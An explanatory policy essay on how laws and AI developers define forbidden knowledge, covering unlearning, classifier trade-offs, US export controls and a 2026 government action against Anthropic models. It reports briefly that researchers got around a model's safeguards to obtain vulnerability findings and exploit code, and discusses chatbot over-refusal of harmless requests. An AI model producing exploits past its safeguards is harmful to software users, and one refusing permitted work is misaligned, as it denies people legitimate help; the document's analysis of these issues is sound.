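# How to specify what an AI system should not know or be able to do

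## What a definition of forbidden knowledge has to do

Laws and policies have long restricted knowledge as well as goods. Export laws stop companies from sending certain technical data abroad, secrecy laws bind officials who handle state secrets, and research policies call for a review before certain biology experiments begin. Lawmakers and developers now have to write such rules for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They have to specify what a model should not learn, how capable it may become before it needs safeguards, and which questions it should not answer. Each rule depends on a definition that separates what is forbidden from what is permitted.

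A definition that works for documents, which have fixed wording and can be locked up, can fail for a model. A model can restate the same content in any wording or language, or split it across separate answers, and a capable one can work out facts that nobody gave it. But the author of a rule first has to decide exactly what about the model the rule forbids.

### Three things a rule can forbid

A law that said "No AI model may reproduce the words of this song" could be read in three ways. It could apply to what the model has stored. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, would then have to be free of the words, and a model that never output them could still break the law. It could apply to what the model is capable of, which would ban any model from which a determined user could get the words, whether or not anyone has tried. Or it could apply only to what the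 model outputs to a given person, in which case the developer could leave the model unchanged and filter the words before they reach the user.

Courts have had to choose between such readings in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on song lyrics that OpenAI's ChatGPT could recite. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found reproduction both in the model, which had memorised the lyrics, and in its answers to users. The court ordered OpenAI to stop both, so a filter on the answers would have met only part of the order. It based its finding that the model stored the lyrics on the model's output, since simple requests, such as one for a chorus, had brought them back.

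A week earlier, in a case about pictures, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion on storage. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, quotes the judge's finding that Stability AI's image model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", though a limited number of the model's pictures did infringe Getty's trade marks. The two courts interpreted different statutes. Meese noted that the German judgment was not final, and Getty takes its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A newer European dispute concerns output. An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

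It is hard to regulate what a model stores because nobody can look up a fact in its parameters and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where each entry has a known location. A developer can remove a text by training a new model without it, but this is very expensive. Most methods for language models only suppress the unwanted output, making it less likely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this more pragmatic because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Bogen and colleagues warn that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that demands removal, though it might satisfy one about what users see.

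A model's answers are also a poor guide to what it has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the difference between the two. They pair every phrasing of the right answer with every plausible wrong answer, and define how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs in which it scores the right answer higher. For the capital of France, pairing "Paris" and "the city of Paris" with "London" and "Rome" gives four pairs. A model that ranks three of them correctly gets 0.75, and perfect knowledge requires a 1 for every phrasing of the question.

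They computed this score for about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, first from the probabilities the model assigns to an answer's words and then from the model's internal activity, using a small trained probe. The internal score was higher in all three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain), by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The models were small, and the gap was 14% in one and 57% in another, so the average may not carry over to current systems. Still, an inspector who only asks questions can approve a model that holds the answer.

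A model can also produce information it never stored. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a particular number even if every text containing it was deleted from the training data. In their more troubling example, a model has seen the health records of people similar to a user, but not the user's own. If the user types in an address and some demographic details, the model can combine them with what it learned and reveal something true about that person's health. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a scientific case. Its Claude Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used as a carrier in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The experimental results were unpublished, so there were no papers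 about those experiments to delete from the training data.

Output, by contrast, can differ from one person to the next while the model stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and went to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions. A law against "any model that can find software flaws" would cover both products, but a law against "any service that tells the public how to exploit software flaws" might cover neither.

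Tests of models divide along similar lines. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biology tests of what a model knows, tests that set it research tasks, and refusal tests, which record only whether it answers. Other studies measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means. These measures can give different results. *BioTIER* describes a trial in which novices using AI models from mid-2025 showed no statistically significant overall gain in laboratory work, though so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect.

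The categories in chatbot filters are often rules about output. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examined 17 sets of these categories. The privacy category of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, covers "Responses that contain sensitive, nonpublic personal information". A developer can comply with that rule and still have a model that contains many home addresses. If the model is open-weight, complying offers little protection, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run them without the filter.

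### Eight styles of definition

Once it is clear what a rule applies to, its author still has to describe what it forbids. The harmless examples below compare the main ways of doing this. Each is a rule about what candidates may not bring into an exam hall.

| Style | What the rule covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| List | Items that the rule names one by one | "No phones, smartwatches or dictionaries." |
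| Function | Whatever serves a stated technical function, whatever its form or name | "Nothing that can store or receive text." |
| Outcome | Whatever is likely to lead to a stated result | "Nothing likely to give an unfair advantage." |
| Official marking | Whatever an authority has stamped | "No paper with the exam board's CONFIDENTIAL stamp." |
| Subject matter | Everything on a topic, whoever wrote it | "Nothing about photosynthesis." |
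| Threshold | Anything above a stated level | "No calculator with more than 32 kilobytes of memory." |
| Named item | One particular thing | "No copy of this year's Paper 2." |
| Set of examples | Whatever resembles the forbidden cases more than the permitted ones | "A plain ruler is fine. A ruler with formulas on the back is not." |

Working rules often combine several kinds of definition. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on chatbots that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, sets aside requests for dangerous knowledge using a rubric with subject categories such as weapons and drugs, a written list of exclusions, and sample questions with verdicts. One sample, which asks how to get a dog reclassified to avoid a ban on its breed, has the verdict "Bureaucratic navigation, not dangerous knowledge". Someone who has read that entry can probably settle a question about a parking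 permit without a further rule, although two readers may generalize from the example differently.

### One launch date under three rules

A paraphrase expresses the same knowledge in other words, another language or another format. For example, a company plans to release a product on 14 March and forbids its customer-service chatbot to reveal the date. The chatbot tells a customer that the product arrives on Pi Day, so called because Americans write 14 March as 3/14.

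Composition means combining individually permitted pieces into something forbidden. For example, the chatbot says in one answer that the launch is in March, and in another, perhaps to a different customer, that it falls on the fourteenth of the month.

Inference can reveal the launch date without anyone disclosing it. The company's warehouse publishes its bookings, which show a new product going out to every shop on 13 March, and a public staff notice bans time off from the next morning. The chatbot works out the date from those two facts, and could do so even if the company had never told it.

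Database designers faced the problems of composition and inference long before chatbots existed. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) traces both to at least 1982 and quotes a technical report that calls them "different but related problems". In that literature, inference occurs when a user deduces protected information from data they can see. Composition is called aggregation, and it occurs when a collection needs more protection than any item in it.

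Suppose the company tries three rules in turn.

| Rule | Paraphrase | Composition | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based: "Never print '14 March', 'March 14' or '14/3'." | Misses "Pi Day" | Misses both halves | Stops the conclusion only in a listed form; lets the two clues through |
| Functional: "Never print anything that identifies the launch day, in any form." | Catches it | Catches it only if the check covers both answers together | Stops the conclusion in any form; lets the two clues through |
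| Outcome-based: "Never give an answer likely to lead a customer to the launch day." | Catches it | Catches it if the check takes account of earlier answers | Covers the clues as well, if the checker foresees the deduction |

The company can add "Pi Day" to its list, then the French and the Japanese for 14 March, then "the day before the Ides", but the list will never be complete. Researchers who grade answers by computer have the same problem. Gekhman and colleagues note that matching strings of letters misjudges paraphrases, and they had a language model compare the answers.

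The functional rule deals with wording but leaves open how much text to judge at once. Of the 365 possible launch days, "in March" leaves 31 and "on a fourteenth" leaves 12, but together they leave only March 14. A check on the whole conversation would detect this, but not if two customers each got one of the answers and shared them. The company could instead forbid any answer that narrows the range of possible days, but then the chatbot could not tell a customer that the product is not in the shops this week.

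In theory, the outcome-based rule has the widest reach, because it requires the checker to predict what a customer will do with an answer. That depends on what the customer already knows. The rule also covers a lorry driver's question about loading times on 13 March and an employee's question about leave.

Under either of the broader rules, the checker usually needs the secret to recognise it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman was probably trained on pictures of him. A company that keeps the date out of its chatbot may therefore have to put the date into the filter.

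### Misses and false positives

A definition can fail by letting through something it should block, or by blocking a harmless request or answer, which is called a false positive. The company's list does both, since it lets "Pi Day" through and blocks the answer "Our Leeds shop is closed on 14 March."

Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other. Bogen and colleagues show this with a developer who wants an image model to have no notion of Spiderman. Removing the official pictures leaves photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but it would also remove much that nobody meant to forbid. Harmless and harmful cases overlap in every feature the rule can use, so any version of the rule will misclassify some of each.

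Developers of AI models often draw the line with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer falls inside a forbidden category. A typical classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks the text or passes the request to a weaker model. Lowering that cut-off catches more forbidden texts but also flags more harmless ones. In an invented example, the company's chatbot receives 100,000 questions a day, of which 100 are attempts to get the launch date. At one setting the classifier catches 95 of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, which is 999 harmless questions. At a stricter setting it catches 99 and wrongly flags 3%, or 2,997, so the company stops four more attempts but annoys about 2,000 more customers. Whether the stricter setting is worth it depends on how much harm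 a missed attempt would do, and a leaked launch date does much less harm than a weapon.

Measurements of real models show the same tradeoff. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a test of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

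A checker that draws finer distinctions, or has more information about who is asking, can reduce both kinds of error at once. Marshall and colleagues mention one project, FalseReject, in which training models to reason in a structured way reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work, meaning work useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A cut that large suggests that the first version of a rule can be well short of the best available trade-off.

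### Who has to apply the rule

A definition also has to be usable by the person or machine that applies it. A customs official with ten minutes to inspect a crate can compare its contents with a list, but can hardly predict what the buyer will do with them. A scientist needs to know before an experiment whether it requires approval, but an outcome-based rule depends on results that do not exist yet.

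A classifier works under tighter limits than either. It has to decide while the user waits, and it normally has access only to the text it is checking, not to the warehouse bookings, the staff notice or the other customer's conversation. Even a checker with every relevant fact might not finish in time. *Inference From Visible Information And Background Knowledge* (2015) studied how hard it is to determine whether a hidden fact follows from the visible ones in a database where some tables are hidden. Even with simple background rules, the time this takes can in the worst case grow exponentially with the amount of visible data. The company might therefore have no classifier that can fully apply its outcome-based rule, even if the rule is only one line long.

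## Export control lists and the text an AI model writes

US export law lists controlled products and then describes, by function, the knowledge that someone would need to make or use them. A company that wants to sell a machine abroad can look for it on the list. The law describes the knowledge by function because nobody could name in advance every document, drawing or phone call that might contain instructions for building the machine.

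### Product lists and the knowledge behind them

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items, known as defence articles. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods such as advanced chips and specialised radios. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares the agencies and product lists for each, and the table adds the terms each regime uses for knowledge.

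| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Product list | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Term for controlled knowledge | "Technical data" | "Technology" |
| Exclusion for public information | "Public domain" | "Published" |

The ITAR definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, covers information "required for" any of ten activities involving a defence article, from design and production to repair and modification. It also covers inventions under a secrecy order and classified information about military items, so information can qualify by its official marking as well as its function. The glossary of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as information "necessary for" developing, producing, using or maintaining an item, which may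 be "in any tangible or intangible form". The Bureau's examples include conversations, formulae and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

Rules of this kind still apply to a text after it is reworded. If a manual contains controlled technical data, so do a French translation, a spoken summary and a table of the same measurements, provided someone could still use them to build the product. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that neither definition depends on whether a person or an AI model produced the information, so both can cover a chatbot's answers.

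### How much of the knowledge the rules cover

Taken literally, "necessary" would cover far too much, including the arithmetic needed to build a radar. The ITAR exclude general principles of science, mathematics and engineering commonly taught in schools and universities, along with basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. The Bureau generally applies the narrower term "required" to the technology on its control list, which covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a product.

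The Bureau explains "required" technology with an imaginary product X, which the list controls only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. With production techniques A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz. To reach 400 MHz, it must also use D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer needs all five techniques.

This settles some cases of composition. A chatbot that explains D on Monday and E on Tuesday has given out controlled technology on both days, and each answer can be judged separately. The Bureau's example leaves open a harder case, in which a manufacturer reaches 400 MHz merely by using A, B and C in an unusual order. By the same logic, the instruction about the order would be controlled, but the individual techniques would not. A model that worked out the order would then have produced the controlled part itself.

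Other entries on the list cover information that is easier to split into uncontrolled parts. Many of them control technology for an item's "use", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Bureau's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) restates its long-standing policy that such an entry applies only if all six are present. The entry doesn't cover a manual on only operation and repair unless it names those activities separately. Someone who asked a chatbot about one activity at a time could collect all six without any single answer meeting the definition.

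Officials have found "peculiarly responsible" hard to define. In 2015 the Bureau proposed a definition with exceptions, such as one for information identical to what manufacturers already used in uncontrolled products. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. The Bureau dropped it and instead clarified the hypothetical example of product X, so people who have to classify a document reason partly by analogy with that example.

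The 2016 rule's draft definition of technology included information "gleaned through visual inspection" of a product. A commenter objected that "gleaned" made the value of the information depend on the viewer's capability, "which is unknowable and unquantifiable", and the Bureau changed the word to "revealed". The new wording is easier to apply, because a machine on display has the same legal status whoever sees it. But a capable model can infer much more from a photograph or a data sheet than most people can, and the definition doesn't account for that difference.

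The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, also covers technology "required" for listed products. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that some states apply the related test for software, "specially designed or modified", more strictly than others. It also reported that many states had not decided how any of these terms apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

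### What counts as public

Both US regimes exclude information that anyone can read in a library, because requiring a licence for it would achieve little. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR do not apply to most unclassified technology once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Publishing it in a journal that anyone can subscribe to, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website all count, as does sending a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publication. When the Bureau revised the provision in 2016, it kept web posting, although one commenter had called it a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the post might soon disappear.

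In two exceptions, the format of the information matters. If someone posts a file online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms, the file stays subject to the EAR. The 2016 rule also kept an older distinction, under which the same encryption source code is exempt in a printed book but subject to the EAR in electronic form.

The ITAR exclusion is narrower, so information can count as published under the EAR and still not qualify under the ITAR. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the ITAR's list of channels, which include bookshops, public libraries, patents and conferences in the United States. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* summarises the rest as open websites and other releases that the US government has authorised.

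According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the EAR do not apply to technology that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. This exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a company gives the researchers for their work. Under the ITAR, as FindLaw's *§ 22.120.11 Public domain* sets out, university research loses its protected status if the university accepts certain restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and attaches specific controls on who may see the results. The same discovery could therefore be controlled at one laboratory but not at another because of the terms of their contracts.

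### Answers built from public sources

Language models learn largely from public text, so what they write is often, but not always, already public. An answer that repeats a textbook contains published information, so the exclusions apply to it.

But a model can also combine sources. Suppose a controlled part needs a certain coating, shape and curing temperature. One paper compares twenty coatings, a patent describes the shape, and a trade magazine gives the temperature for a similar but larger part. A chatbot picks the coating that suits the shape, adjusts the temperature for the smaller size and writes out a single procedure that appears in none of these public sources. Choosing the coating is composition, and adjusting the temperature is inference.

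Just Security argues that such an answer may be new controlled information, because nobody has published it. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, so it is not published merely because anyone can use the chatbot. Under the EAR, if the user posts the reply on an open website, it becomes published and later readers can pass it on freely, even though the original answer may have needed a licence.

The argument is persuasive for the adjusted temperature, which no source contained. It is weaker for an answer that only puts three published facts next to each other. The exclusions contain no test of how much a combination must add to count as new information, so a lawyer could reasonably treat a well-organised summary either way.

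Export controls apply to the transfer of information, not to a model's ability to work it out. No export takes place when a model in Ohio stores or deduces an entire controlled procedure, or when an American in Ohio reads it. Sending the model's parameters abroad raises a separate question about controls on entire models. US nuclear secrecy rules, unlike export controls, can cover a weapon design that a person derives independently.

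### A test with plain questions

The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy organisation, tested whether AI models would produce technical data controlled under ITAR. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List, and assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. Just Security reports that every model gave answers that probably would in at least one category. The testers asked directly and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

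The institute presented the test as a proof of concept. It did not publish the categories, to avoid giving others a way to evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how sensitive the answers were. "At least one category" could also describe a model that stayed within the rules in nearly all the others.

The testers also did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. Accuracy affects the legal conclusion as well as the danger, because information that does not work is hard to describe as "required" for making a product. An expert can recognise that an answer has the form and detail of technical data without knowing whether an engineer could rely on it. Still, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more capable, so errors that might have kept some of those answers outside the definition are probably less common now.

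### The same answer for different readers

A developer might respond by having the model, or a classifier, check each answer before sending it. Just Security doubts that this can work. Experts often need hours to compare technical details with the regulations, and their conclusion also depends on who will receive the information. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot can't reliably tell these readers apart, because users can hide their location and lie about their nationality.

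The check would also have to establish whether the information was already public. A classifier that receives only the answer cannot do that, because it would need information about which parts came from published work and which the model derived.

The developer could avoid these problems by treating every reader as the most restricted one and blocking anything that resembles controlled information, but this would also block a great deal of ordinary engineering and teaching, because the two lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing, computing and much else. Just Security adds that US companies would lose business to Chinese developers without comparable restrictions, and security would gain little if foreign models gave the same answers. The EAR allow officials to relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but officials decide this case by case, and a general-purpose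 model could produce information under many entries at once.

If a controlled answer reaches a foreign user, legal responsibility depends on who counts as the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item. The foreign user receives the information and so cannot be the exporter. Just Security concludes that, for a closed model, the best candidate for exporter is the company that developed it and gave the user access, because that company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties do not require intent, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

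That is a legal argument, not a ruling. One could object that a developer who cannot predict an answer hardly determines and controls its sending, though the same developer could have withheld the service. Just Security wrote that neither agency had yet given authoritative guidance on model outputs. In August 2026 the regulations' definitions of technical data and published information still did not mention AI-written text. In a 2026 analysis, SIPRI asked governments for clearer guidance on AI algorithms, training data and models.

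### Foreign colleagues and biological safety tests

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes an American in a Manhattan office who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague, which the law treats as an export to Canada.

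AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who may use models internally before the developer has added the public version's safeguards. Companies and universities that handle controlled technology already manage this risk with written control plans. They screen staff, log access, train employees and run audits. An AI company can do the same because it knows its employees' nationalities and can record what they ask the model, which is much harder with anonymous customers.

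Bloomfield and colleagues complain that the rules hinder safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers ask specialists to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the leading specialists are foreign, and both their questions and the model's answers may contain controlled information. A licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish the tests within weeks. A company can then delay the release, exclude the foreign specialists or risk breaking the law.

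Licensing is less of an obstacle under the EAR than under the ITAR. The EAR require no licence for some biological technology sent to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. The agencies that administer the two sets of rules can both issue authorisations that last several years, so a regular tester would not have to apply each time.

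Bloomfield and colleagues name no test that a company cancelled or cut short for this reason, so the harm they describe is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI did list export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in an October 2025 submission to the White House, and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose written guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations, with staff screening, record-keeping and audits. They also acknowledge that export law can encourage testing, because a company that may be liable for its model's answers has a reason to find out what they contain.

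### How "intrusion software" caught defensive work

In computer security, an earlier functional definition also covered the people working against the harm. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls aimed at companies that sold hacking and surveillance tools to governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To qualify, the software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program ran instructions from outside.

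The members controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The definition described the surveillance tools accurately, but it also described the work of security researchers who write small programs to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher who explained such a program to a software maker in another country might have needed an export licence, and so might a company whose staff in two countries were studying the same attack. The Bureau proposed US rules in 2015 but held them back after strong objections from security companies and researchers, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

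In 2017 the members revised the entry to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and software limited to installing authorised updates. The Bureau's glossary now defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it.

The revision kept technical function as a criterion and added purpose and recipient. This was sensible, because an attacker's program and a researcher's proof can be identical, so a more detailed description of the code could not have separated them. The drawback is that nobody can now classify an explanation of a software flaw from its text alone. An employee who emails the software maker's security team knows who will read the message, but a chatbot answering a stranger usually has to rely on what the stranger says about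 who they are.

### Controls that need no list

Some export controls, known as "catch-all" controls, cover items that appear on no list if they are going to a forbidden use. This makes them close to an outcome-based definition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the US version in a GPT-4-era analysis. The US rule bars anyone from exporting US-origin goods, software or technology without a licence if they know that the item will help to develop, produce or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

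A rule like this depends on what the exporter knows, so rewording the information or splitting it up makes no difference if the exporter knows what the pieces are for. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out is not protected. Exporters must also resolve suspicious circumstances, or "red flags", before they go ahead. These duties suit a company with a few hundred known customers, but a chatbot company has millions of users, most of whom never state a purpose. CSET notes that the controls do not apply where the exporter has neither knowledge nor a warning from the Bureau.

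A related set of controls bars Americans and US companies, anywhere in the world, from supporting the development of such weapons, even if they rely only on published research or open-source software. This closes the gap left by the publication exclusions, because these controls restrict assistance rather than information. But "support" is broad enough to include any service that may assist or benefit the weapons work. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that this could deter American researchers from testing a model's safeguards by getting it to describe steps towards a biological weapon. They believe the law should not treat such testing as support, and want the Bureau to confirm this in writing.

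## US export controls on whole AI models

A government that can't sort a model's answers into controlled and uncontrolled ones can control the whole model instead. The US Commerce Department has tried this twice, without describing any dangerous knowledge either time. In January 2025 it set a limit based on the computation used to train a model, and in June 2026 it named two models in a letter to their developer.

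### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first attempt was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a large package on advanced chips that the outgoing Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025. It added an entry to the Commerce Control List for model weights (a model's parameters). According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covered any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition). Sending the weights abroad would generally have required a licence, which officials would normally have refused if the recipient's headquarters was outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories.

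The Bureau of Industry and Security considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Its count included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but not collecting and selecting the training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A developer can estimate the main part of the count before training starts, using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the limit. With 15 trillion tokens, it would need 9 × 10^25 and fall below the limit, though its abilities would probably be little different.

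Open-weight models were exempt because the export rules don't apply to published technology. If a company privately trained an open-weight model further, the resulting model became subject to the controls once the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a base figure, whichever was higher. The law firm Perkins Coie described the base figure as the total training operations, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described it as the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

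The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt, so the effective limit would have risen as open-weight models improved.

The rule also did not restrict remote use. Its conditions for approved overseas data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), stated that they did not prohibit giving customers access to a model over the internet. A foreign customer could have asked a controlled model any question but could not have received a copy of it.

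Perkins Coie estimated that the limit was about twice the training computation of the most advanced models of the time, so it covered no existing model. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's answers), expanding an already trained model, and spending more computation when the model answers. The Bureau counted fine-tuning towards the limit, but computation spent on answering is not training, so it did not count. The proxy could also cover models that pose little risk. A model trained only on poetry would have needed a licence if its training used 2 × 10^26 operations.

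Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and notes that nobody had enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

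The replacement applies to chips instead of models. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. That amount is roughly 760 high-end chips, by the conversion Perkins Coie used in 2025.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Under the deemed-export rule, this included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own staff.

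Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a rule. Commerce had often sent these letters to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China, generally about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

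Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom it could still serve under the letter. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship information.

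On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Commerce based the exemption on who would use the model.

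Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so.

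### The dispute over the trigger

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who publicly gave the government's side, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards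 and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, carries out such evaluations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the letter arrived, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic then tested other models on the examples in the Amazon report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

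Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. They pointed to similar abilities in other widely available models, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. The government has not published an evaluation that contradicts them.

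Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### When other models already have the capability

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the capability was unique to one developer or model, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

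If the purpose is to limit uplift, a model has to be compared with other models. An attacker who can get the same help from GPT-5.5 loses almost nothing when Fable 5 goes offline. The 2025 rule made such a comparison when it exempted closed models that had less training than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass partly on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The Amazon finding would score low on that measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

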